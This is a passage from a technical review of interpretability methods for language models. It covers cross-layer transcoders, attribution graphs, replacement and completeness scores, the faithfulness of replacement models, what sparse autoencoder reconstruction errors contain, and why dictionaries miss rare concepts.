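The match is exact because the error terms add back whatever the CLT fails to explain, so it is not evidence that the CLT explains the model well. A CLT with no features would match just as exactly, because ŷ^ℓ would be zero and the error would be the entire MLP output. The match also holds for only one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds local replacement models from ordinary transcoders, points out that the error terms are specific to the input. For a new prompt, researchers have to run the original model again to get new error terms.

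With attention and rescaling fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation threshold. A feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, which researchers can draw as an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidates for the next token and the error nodes, one for each layer and token. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

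a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's strength and w_(s→t) is the fixed connection between them.

In one of the paper's examples, a prompt introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and leaves its acronym unfinished after the N, and the model completes it with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and these feed a feature that promotes "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" in the original model, the feature for an acronym starting with "DA" weakened, as the graph predicted.

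Error nodes send edges to other nodes but receive none, so a researcher can trace a feature back to whatever activated it but cannot do the same for an error node.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start by dropping the signs of the edges and rescaling them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If M is the resulting matrix of edges, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

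B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)^(−1) − I

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features. The rest starts at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

Suppose an output takes 0.6 of its input from feature A and 0.4 from an error node. Feature A takes half of its own input from the prompt and half from an earlier error node. The only path from the prompt to the output runs through A, so the replacement score is

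0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

For the completeness score, the output counts with weight 1 and has an explained share of 0.6. Feature A counts with weight 0.6, its influence on the output, and has an explained share of 0.5:

(1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.9 / 1.6 ≈ 0.56

The completeness score gives full credit for the edge from A to the output, even though half of A's own input is unexplained. The replacement score multiplies the explained fractions along the path. A third step that was also half explained would cut the replacement score to 0.15 but lower the completeness score only to about 0.55.

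For an example prompt about contacting a patent examiner, the graph from the CLT with 10 million features has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With the same total number of features in per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37. The per-layer graph explains nearly as much of each step as the CLT graph, but much less of the whole path.

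Most of the CLT's advantage seems to come from shorter paths rather than from explaining each step better. For another example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give an average path length of 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, about 60% remains after 2.3 steps, while at 78% per step about 40% remains after 3.7. This rough calculation combines figures from two prompts, but the results are close to the actual replacement scores.

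Scores with these names do not always measure the same thing. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that the online platform Neuronpedia has versions that count only features a researcher has placed in a group.

### What the scores leave out

Neither score covers how attention patterns form. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". A language model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt" and copies it. The attribution graph for this prompt shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one. It doesn't show why the head attended to that word, because the attention pattern is held fixed. The word "National" likewise has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention.

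They found many cases in which this makes a graph essentially useless. In one, Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but did not show how the model identified B as the correct option. Further experiments revealed three features that mark the correct option and are crucial to the answer. A graph can still score well in such a case because influence that travels through a fixed attention pattern counts as explained. Newer tools have begun to fill this gap, including one from the research group OpenMOSS, now available on Neuronpedia, that also traces attention.

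The graph also leaves out inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, which the graph doesn't show. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". That works only if the researcher already suspects what to compare, because tens of millions of other features are also inactive.

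Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it to the most influential nodes. The average scores that Ameisen and colleagues report are for unpruned graphs, which are too large to read in full. When they count pruned nodes as errors, the completeness score for another acronym prompt is 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55 and 0.58 with 27. The paper's diagrams are simpler still, with similar features merged by hand. The researchers chose not to score these diagrams because they omit necessary but unremarkable parts of the computation.

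The scores also don't measure whether each feature's label is correct. When the researchers checked the activity of features in the addition circuits on every pair of two-digit numbers, they found many mistakes in their own labels. For example, they had mislabeled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums that end in 5. Such mistakes are probably more common for subjects that nobody can check so thoroughly.

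### When error nodes hide the explanation

In one of the paper's examples, the model refused a prompt that asked for harmful software in words with scrambled letters and capitals. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had caused the refusal. They find this unsurprising because the prompt was so unlike the CLT's training text.

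The model evidently recognized enough of the request to refuse it, and that recognition depended on activity the CLT could not describe. This could not be predicted from the average error of 21.7%, which is mostly an average over ordinary text. The local replacement model would also match the original exactly here, because the error nodes supply whatever the CLT misses.

Ameisen and colleagues found interesting mechanisms in other graphs despite the error nodes. But Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that error nodes are often so common that they block the tracing of important circuits. This finding comes from an August 2025 joint replication by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode.

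### Replications on open models

The replications have mostly used small models, partly because CLTs take a lot of compute to train. Each feature needs a decoder vector for every later layer, so the number of decoder weights grows quickly with depth. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours.

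In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software that reduces the computing resources this requires. Training a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, took them 17 hours on eight H100s. Their CLTs for this model and GPT-2 explain about 70 to 80% of the variance, with completeness scores around 0.95 and replacement scores around 0.8. These scores are well above the 0.80 and 0.61 for the patent prompt, although the reconstruction error is about twice that of the CLT for the 18-layer model. Differences in the models, the prompts and the number of active features could all contribute, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

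How often a replacement model predicts the same next token as the original depends just as much on the test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for Qwen3 0.6B matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time. It used prompts from the study's own tasks, whereas Ameisen and colleagues filtered out tokens that were easy for their model to predict. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that accuracy stays close to the original when transcoders replace only the late layers, but falls when they replace every layer for all parts of the image.

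Reducing the reconstruction error does not always improve the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues gave transcoders a direct linear connection from the MLP's input to its output. This lowered the error but did not improve the replacement score on GPT-2. They suspect that the direct connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. In another test, they fine-tuned all of a GPT-2 replacement model's transcoders together to match the original model's predictions. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the unexplained variance stayed at about 0.23 and the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

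In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show more clearly that lower reconstruction error doesn't always mean better performance. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear correction to the output. These replacement models had higher reconstruction error than transcoders but predicted the original model's output better on every model tested. Transcoders therefore capture some parts of the MLP output that have little effect on the model's behavior, and miss others that affect it more than their size suggests.

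### Matching outputs with a different mechanism

Even a replacement model with no error could compute its outputs through different steps from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the degree to which the two models share the same steps. If the steps differ, the graph does not show how the original model works, and the two models' outputs can diverge on unfamiliar inputs.

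Olah's toy example shows how this happens. A small network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, with one neuron for positive values and one for negative values:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns exactly these two parts for each number. Olah then made one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that activates on this input and produces the whole answer at once, though the network itself has nothing like it. The sparsity penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three, so training favors memorizing a common input over computing the answer as the network does.

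Olah suggests that transcoders for real models have less room to use a different method from the model's, because they have to match the true output of every layer and not only the final answer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same data in memory after every step would probably be the same program.

To test faithfulness directly, Ameisen and colleagues changed an activation in both the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared difference of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. When nothing is changed, the error nodes make the two models agree exactly. But the error nodes are constants, so they don't adjust when something upstream changes.

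Larger dictionaries did not help. They have lower reconstruction errors, but the largest CLTs showed signs of slightly lower faithfulness.

Tests of individual features gave better results. The researchers switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Their more detailed case studies mostly confirmed the expected effects, although they usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They caution that direct effects between two features are almost certain to appear because of how the experiments work, so the real test is whether effects further along the chain appear too.

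*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives another sign that a replacement can have low error but use a different mechanism from the original model. It describes transcoder-like parts that reproduce the difference between a model and a version trained for reasoning. Without one term in the training loss, activation errors stayed low, but the output became much worse when these parts replaced only some of the layers. The parts had apparently learned to depend on each other instead of each imitating its own layer.

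Comparisons with known mechanisms support this. Earlier work found neurons in GPT-2 small that complete phrases such as "from the year 1711 to 17" by promoting years later than the starting year. Goodfire's CLT recovered relevant features, but they split the computation differently. One of the most influential features promotes high numbers, especially those above 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year. Another contributes only when the starting year ends in a number between 6 and 14. Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar difference for addition. There is evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show tables of remembered combinations.

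Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the MLP and the transcoder in Gemma 3 4B using the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3. Nearly all of this agreement came from features that closely match a single neuron, and the other features alone reached about 0.05. Those other features were also less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second run.

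Olah proposed training transcoders to match the Jacobian, which removed the memorized feature from his toy example. He would not expect or want a perfect match in a real model, because superposition adds many small entries to the Jacobian that correspond to no mechanism. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore not as bad as it looks, but it is still low.

These results matter for learning from a model because they concern the part that a decomposition claims to explain. Many of the features that match no neuron are readable. Some respond to specific two-word phrases that no neuron picks out, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents them. Someone who reads a transcoder's dictionary to learn how a model solves a problem could end up with a method that works on the training data but that only the transcoder uses.

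### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) may be especially prone to leaving out intermediate steps in the original model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper by Georg Lange and colleagues, argues that the training objective rewards them for doing so. A feature in an early layer can write directly to any later layer, so it can supply a result that the original model computes in stages.

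Such shortcuts reduce the penalty on active features. Suppose a feature writes with strength 1 to each of four layers. Its four decoder vectors, joined end to end, have a length of √4 = 2. If c times the feature's activation is 1, its penalty is λ · tanh(2), or about 0.96λ. Four separate features with the same strength and activation, each writing to one layer, would have a total penalty of 4λ · tanh(1), or about 3.05λ.

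Lange and colleagues tested this on a two-layer network they built by hand. It has four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second checks whether both are true. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The original network, however, fails without its intermediate results.

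The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods gave different explanations for a memorized passage from a software license. The per-layer graph combined memorized associations with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Those features also worked on an invented license, but they had no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph looked like pure memorization. A researcher using only the CLT would have missed the role of grammar and concluded that the model had simply memorized the text.

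Lange and colleagues accept that this does not settle which graph is right, because nobody knows the true mechanism and the extra step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. One early reader similarly objected that the license example might show only that this CLT had missed one feature.

Another reader questioned whether a missing step matters if the replacement model always gives the right output. On this view, faithfulness matters only because it affects predictions on new inputs, and the toy example would be more convincing if the CLT failed on inputs outside the original 16. Lange agreed that this would be a useful test, but holds that two circuits can agree on every input and still be different. The reader's standard may well be enough for predicting a model's behavior, but not for learning a method from the model, because a lookup table with the right answers does not contain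 the method.

Ameisen and colleagues had recognized this risk, but saw a reason to accept it, because the CLT makes graphs much easier to read. Several layers often amplify the same concept in turn. In a graph from per-layer transcoders, the word "Copenhagen" produced a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The CLT reduced this path to features in the first layer. But this also hides how features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other along the path. If that reinforcement also happens in the original model, the CLT's version is unfaithful.

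Shabalin and Piotrowski report preliminary evidence for the critics' view. In two open CLTs, the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a concept that several layers compute together would not resemble a single neuron either, so the result is consistent with both views.

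Lange and colleagues suggest applying a separate penalty for each layer that a feature writes to, or limiting how many layers ahead it can write. No one has tested either idea systematically, though a brief trial of the first on Qwen3 models showed little change in how the active features were spread across layers. Per-layer transcoders rule out these long shortcuts, but their paths are longer and pass through more error nodes. For now, researchers have to choose between graphs that may omit real steps and graphs that leave more of the path unexplained.

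## Whether the model uses what is left over

A decomposition that misses a fifth of the variance could still be complete for practical purposes if later layers didn't use that fifth. Researchers test this by removing the remainder, which means running the model on the SAE's reconstruction, and measuring how the model's predictions change. The results are hard to interpret because the reconstruction may lack something that later layers use, or it may contain something false, such as a feature at the wrong strength. Both make the predictions worse, but only missing content is evidence that the model uses something the dictionary doesn't have.

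### The loss from splicing in a reconstruction

The simplest test replaces x with SAE(x) at one layer, for every token, and runs the rest of the model as usual. The resulting loss is called the spliced-in loss. Loss is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Many papers turn this into a percentage by comparing it with the loss after setting the whole activation to zero:

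loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

A score of 1 means that the reconstruction leaves the model's loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means that it is no better than replacing the activation with zeros. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a recent paper that uses this measure. Zeros are very easy to beat, since zeroing the residual stream erases nearly everything the model has computed so far, and Gao and colleagues criticized the measure for this reason. Their dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss. If zeroing the activation raised the loss by 10 nats, the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats, enough to lower the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 16%.

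Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the damage in training compute. With the SAE spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, even though the SAE scored 98.2% on another scale.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer work mostly reports the increase in loss directly. Delisle and Tan spliced SAEs with 64 active features into the middle layers of several models. The loss rose by 0.080 nats in Gemma 2 9B, 0.089 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.115 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.238 in Pythia 6.9B. These increases lower the probability of the correct token by 8 to 21%. The dictionaries were only four times as wide as the residual stream, so larger ones should do better.

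Some of this damage has little to do with missing concepts. SAEs normally learn only to minimize squared error, which counts all directions equally, whether or not they affect the output. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained finished SAEs for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B on another 25 million tokens, with an added term that rewards matching the original model's predictions. This removed 20 to 50% of the increase in loss. Other repairs, such as a small linear correction after the SAE or slight adjustments to the language model itself, had similar benefits, but combining them added little, so they seem to fix the same fault. An adjustment to the SAE of rank 2, about the smallest possible, gave more than half of the benefit, even though it is far too small to supply thousands of missing concepts.

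Delisle and Tan made another repair of this kind by giving the dominant direction a separate channel, which reduced the damage by up to 44% with the same number of active features.

A low spliced-in loss is also weak evidence that the features are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose feature directions could move only slightly from their random starting values. On spliced-in loss, these SAEs roughly matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. Spliced-in loss measures how much useful information gets through the SAE, and a lot can get through a dictionary of nearly random directions.

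Engels and colleagues used splicing to compare the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they ran the model on SAE(x) plus one part at a time and measured how much of the lost performance each restored. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have restored slightly more than its share.

The model's output therefore depends on both parts. If Engels and colleagues are right that the linear part is mostly missing features and the nonlinear part is mostly the SAE's own mistakes, then missing features and mistakes do about equal harm in proportion to their size. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, where the two parts are about equally large, about half the damage would come from content that the model uses and the dictionary lacks. This estimate is only as reliable as the split, which can count missing features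 as nonlinear error.

### The dispute over "pathological" errors

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors change a model's predictions much more than random errors of the same size. He replaced each activation in GPT-2 small with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. He then compared the new predictions with the original ones using the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Gurnee called the errors pathological and worried that SAEs were systematically missing important parts of what the model represents.

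Neither shrinkage nor errors building up over a text explained the gap. When he replaced only a single token's activation, so that errors could not build up, the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage. The gap varied a lot between tokens. Many reconstructions were no worse than a typical random point, while others were far worse. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers too, but he found no link between the size of the gap and how rare the token was.

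The comparison was weak because a random direction in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream is spread evenly over all the dimensions, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Most of a random change therefore lies along directions in which activations hardly vary, and later layers are unlikely to respond much to it.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tried a more realistic comparison in an interim report later that year. They drew random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and moved the original activation toward them. But this introduced a different problem. Moving a fraction t of the way from x to another activation x′ gives

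(1 − t) · x + t · x′

which weakens everything in the original activation as well as adding something new. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that this weakening makes a change considerably more disruptive, and Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report saying that he was now less confident in part of it.

Lee and Heimersheim instead took two unrelated activations, x₁ and x₂, and moved the original along the difference between them. If each activation is a sum of feature directions d_i with strengths f_i, this difference is

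x₁ − x₂ = Σ [f_i(x₁) − f_i(x₂)] · d_i

so it consists of real features and doesn't involve the original activation. They reproduced Gurnee's result with evenly spread random directions. With the new comparison, most of the gap closed. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, reconstruction errors and the new random changes had almost the same effect, although the match varied considerably between layers, and they could not explain why.

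"Pathological" was therefore the wrong word, at least for GPT-2 small, but the errors aren't harmless. A reconstruction error affects the output about as much as a mixture of real features of the same length, and far more than evenly spread noise. This counts against the idea that the remainder is noise that the model ignores. It doesn't show that the dictionary lacks those features, because an SAE that gives the wrong strengths to features it already has would also produce an error made of real features.

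The length of an error can also be a poor guide to its effect. Lee and Heimersheim tested SAEs trained end to end, which learn to preserve the model's output instead of only its activations. These SAEs make longer errors than ordinary SAEs, but the errors change the model's predictions less. Moving an activation along one of these error directions had little effect up to a distance of about 50, after which the effect rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. An SAE can therefore leave out much of an activation with little effect on the predictions if it is trained to preserve the model's output.

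Heimersheim and Mendel's other main result suggests why. They found that real activations in GPT-2 small sit on plateaus, where small changes in random directions barely affect the output. In one example, the predictions stayed almost the same until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance had no such plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel propose that the plateaus come from error correction. Superposition causes interference between features, so the network needs a way to suppress small amounts of noise spread over many features. If this is right, the model should suppress a remainder of that kind, and the damage from splicing comes from errors that are too large or too concentrated to suppress.

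It could also come from the reconstruction lying off the plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by adding up SAE features. The plateaus were missing even when the features had statistics and geometry like those of real activations. A reconstruction is also a sum of SAE features, though a better chosen one, so later layers may handle it less well than a real activation for reasons unrelated to any particular missing concept.

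### Sparse feature circuits

Splicing measures an average effect over ordinary text, so it can't show what the remainder does in any particular computation. Researchers can study that by removing error nodes from a circuit. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced a suitable method, sparse feature circuits, in 2024. These circuits resemble the attribution graphs built with cross-layer transcoders, and their nodes are also active features and errors, but they use SAEs for the residual stream and for the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks at every layer.

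To find the nodes that matter for a task, the method compares two prompts that call for different answers, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". A number m measures the model's preference between the answers. Here it could be the score for "have" minus the score for "has". The effect of a node is the change in m when researchers run the model on one prompt but give that node its value from the other:

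effect = m(clean prompt, node set to a_patch) − m(clean prompt)

Running the model again for every node would take too long, so the method estimates each node's effect from a gradient, as ∇_a m · (a_patch − a_clean). The circuit consists of the nodes whose estimated effects exceed a threshold.

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit works by itself. Researchers replace every node outside the circuit with its average value over the task's prompts and compute

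F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the result for the circuit, m(M) for the full model and m(∅) for a model with every node replaced by its average. Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 5.0, the circuit alone by 3.2 and the averaged model by 0.5. Then F = 2.7 / 4.5 = 0.6.

The formula is unreliable when the full model only slightly favors the right verb. If m(M) were 0.6 in this example, the denominator would be 0.1 and F would be 27. This problem affected a study from AI Safety Camp, a research program, that used the method to investigate error nodes in Gemma 2 2B. When the group kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the full model favored the right verb by more than 4, the average faithfulness of a circuit with about a thousand nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

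### Removing the errors from subject-verb agreement

The task was to choose the right verb after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate". The verb has to agree with "girls", although "assistants" is closer. Marks and colleagues had found that the most influential error nodes in this circuit were in the residual stream at the last word.

The Safety Camp group replaced those errors with their averages at every layer except the last two and left the features in place. Faithfulness dropped to 0.13. By this measure, the model nearly lost the ability to choose the verb, although its SAEs have features for plural subjects.

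The group then tried to repair the damage without putting the errors back, by setting features in later layers to the values they had in the undamaged model. Restoring about 25 features per layer in layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to roughly 0.75 to 0.85. Restoring just one feature for a plural subject, at layer 18, was not enough, though the group had hoped it would be. Restoring features in layers 16 and 17 alone did little.

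This suggests that the errors affect the output mostly by contributing to features in layers 18 and 19, rather than through a separate path. But the restored features largely contain the answer, so putting them back could make up for almost any damage at earlier layers. The group recognized that a successful repair would be consistent with their hypothesis but would not establish it.

Removing errors from only some layers showed roughly where they matter. Removing them from short runs of layers before layer 10 had little effect, whereas removing them from layers 11 to 18 together cut faithfulness to about 0.3. Models often compensate for the loss of a single part, so the small effect of removing errors from a short run may understate what those errors do.

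### What the errors could be doing

The group's own explanation was cross-layer superposition, an idea from Anthropic that a network spreads the work of computing a concept over several layers, each of which adds part of the result to the residual stream. Suppose four successive layers each add a quarter of a concept's final vector. The squared length of the partial vector is 1/16 of its final value after the first layer, 1/4 after the second and 9/16 after the third. If the sparsity penalty makes the SAE at each layer drop any vector whose squared length is below a third of the final value, the concept will be in the error at the first two layers and in the dictionary at the last two. The partial vectors in the error are real computation, but training doesn't reward an SAE for giving them features.

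Another explanation is that the errors contain ordinary intermediate features that the SAEs lack. The group found this less convincing because the early error nodes connect mainly to each other. That suggests they share content, and it would be strange for about a dozen SAEs in a row to miss the same features for something as common as verb agreement. But the sparsity penalty applies at every layer, and it would tend to make every SAE omit the missing features if they are weak or if each one needs several directions to represent.

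The model could also have several mechanisms for the same task. Training might leave an older, cruder method in place after a better one develops, and the SAEs might capture only the newer one. But removing the SAE errors nearly destroyed the behavior, which is a larger effect than one would expect from losing only the older method.

Finally, the damage could come mostly from disturbing the model. During training, later layers never saw activations with the errors averaged out, and they might fail for that reason alone. Delisle and Tan show how removing something can mislead. In four models, they removed individual features that seemed very important to the output. Between 88 and 100% of the damage came from upsetting a balance, created by the SAE itself, in which the features' unwanted components cancel out.

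When the Safety Camp group replaced an error with the error from the other prompt, the model shifted toward the other prompt's verb. There is no reason to expect a general disturbance to favor that verb, which counts against disturbance as the whole explanation. The errors evidently contain information about the subject that the model uses.

Even so, the information in the error may concern only features already in the dictionary. The group used SAEs from Gemma Scope, whose reconstructions tend to have smaller norms than the original activations. If an SAE understates the strength of its plural feature, the missing part of that feature ends up in the error, and swapping errors between prompts would shift the verb in this way. Researchers could check this by removing the part of each error that lies along the directions of active features, then repeating the swap.

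Other experiments would help distinguish between the remaining explanations. One reader suggested restoring only the linear or only the nonlinear part of each error. Missing features become more likely if the linear part repairs the circuit, but if only the nonlinear part does, the errors may just be keeping the activations realistic. Another test is to use larger dictionaries, which should reduce the errors' influence if the missing features are ordinary ones. To test cross-layer superposition, the group tried to train a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features each span several layers. Finding one crosscoder feature that accounts for the errors at several layers would be good evidence of such superposition. However, many of the crosscoder's features never became active, and the group did not get a usable result.

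They also looked for information that might exist only in the errors. A network can represent combinations such as "either Alice said this or it is true, but not both", which might help its computations but would be too obscure for an SAE to learn. Simple classifiers could detect such combinations in the errors, and at first seemed to do better there than on the full activations, but this advantage disappeared when the group trained them by a more reliable method.

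For now, this circuit is good evidence that the model uses part of the remainder, but much weaker evidence that this part involves unknown concepts. Plural subjects are a familiar concept, and later layers have features for them. The decomposition seems to miss how the model computes those features.

### Do feature circuits describe a task or a prompt?

A circuit that accounts for one prompt may not describe how the model performs the task in general. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They asked whether the same parts of a task's circuit recur from prompt to prompt (consistency) and whether removing the circuit harms that task more than others (specificity). They mostly studied neurons and larger components in five models of up to about 4 billion parameters, but they also built sparse feature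 circuits for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features after each of its 26 layers.

On these prompts, the SAEs' FVU ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. An SAE can therefore leave half of the variance unexplained on a particular task even if it does much better on ordinary text. The FVU at layer 22 may be high partly because the prompts are so alike, which may leave little variance to divide the error by.

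Li and Subramani kept every error fixed at its original value, as in a local replacement model, so the remainder stayed in place when they removed features. They counted a feature as part of a task's circuit if its estimated effect ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.

By this definition, the shared feature circuit covered only 17% of an individual prompt's circuit on average, compared with 9% for neurons and at least 91% for whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Dictionaries four times as large did not improve consistency on the three tasks tested. But the feature circuits were specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy more than removing another task's circuit did. The difference was 28% of baseline accuracy. It was about the same for neuron circuits, at 30%, although these were ten times as large. There was no difference for whole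 components, because most tasks depend on the same ones.

The low consistency is a problem for learning a general method from a model. In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" and has to supply the other name. Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that the prompts shared, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead removed each prompt's most influential features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt.

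In the same experiment, the model stopped producing the name even though all of the errors were still in place, so the errors could not supply the answer without the features. In the agreement task, a correct answer depended on the errors as well as the features.

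## Why rare and widely spread concepts are left out first

SAE dictionaries have features for plural subjects, which are common in English, but not for many other concepts. The gaps depend largely on how SAEs learn. Training favors concepts that appear often and concepts that lie along a single direction, so rare or widely spread concepts tend to be left unexplained.

### How frequency decides which concepts get a feature

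With a fixed penalty λ per active feature, activating a feature for a concept of strength s, at right angles to everything else, lowers the loss on that token by s² − λ. If the concept is present in a fraction p of tokens, having the feature lowers the average loss by

p · (s² − λ)

If s² is greater than λ, the concept is worth a feature however rare it is, as long as the dictionary has room. When room is short, training should favor the concepts for which this quantity is largest. A concept 100 times rarer than another must then be about ten times as strong to compete with it.

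A rare concept can only partly make up for its rarity by being strong when it appears. Current SAEs typically describe an activation with 50 to 100 features, so an average feature supplies one or two percent of the squared length. Even a concept that supplied the whole activation would contribute only 50 to 100 times as much as an average feature, while the frequencies of concepts in text differ by factors of many millions.

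Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) formalize this argument in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They treat training as dividing a fixed number of features among concepts. If every concept is either absent or present at one fixed strength, the best dictionary of N features has one for each of the N most common concepts. If the frequency of the r-th most common concept is proportional to r^(−(1+α)), the error from missing concepts shrinks as N^(−α). Gao et al. and Engels et al. found the same kind of power law in real SAEs.

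An illustration with invented numbers shows how much such a dictionary could miss. Suppose a model has a billion equally strong concepts, and the frequency of each is proportional to 1/rank, as is roughly true of words. The sum of 1/r up to n is about ln n + 0.577. A dictionary with the 10 million most common concepts then covers

(ln 10⁷ + 0.577) / (ln 10⁹ + 0.577) = 16.7 / 21.3 ≈ 0.78

or 78% of all occurrences, but only 1% of the concepts. If the concepts didn't overlap, its FVU would be about 0.22, which is normal for a current SAE. A dictionary ten times larger would cover 89% of occurrences and still miss 90% of the concepts. This is an illustration and not a measurement, because nobody knows how many concepts a large model has or how common they are.

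The share of occurrences that a dictionary covers depends heavily on the assumed frequencies. In the model by Michaud and colleagues, Engels and colleagues' exponent of 0.317 for Gemma 2 9B would mean that frequencies fall as r^(−1.317). The same dictionary would then cover more than 99% of occurrences but still only 1% of the concepts.

### Evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet

The clearest evidence from a large model comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which used Anthropic's three dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active features on the last token and had Claude describe what each responds to. A person then judged whether any description was specific to the concept.

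Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

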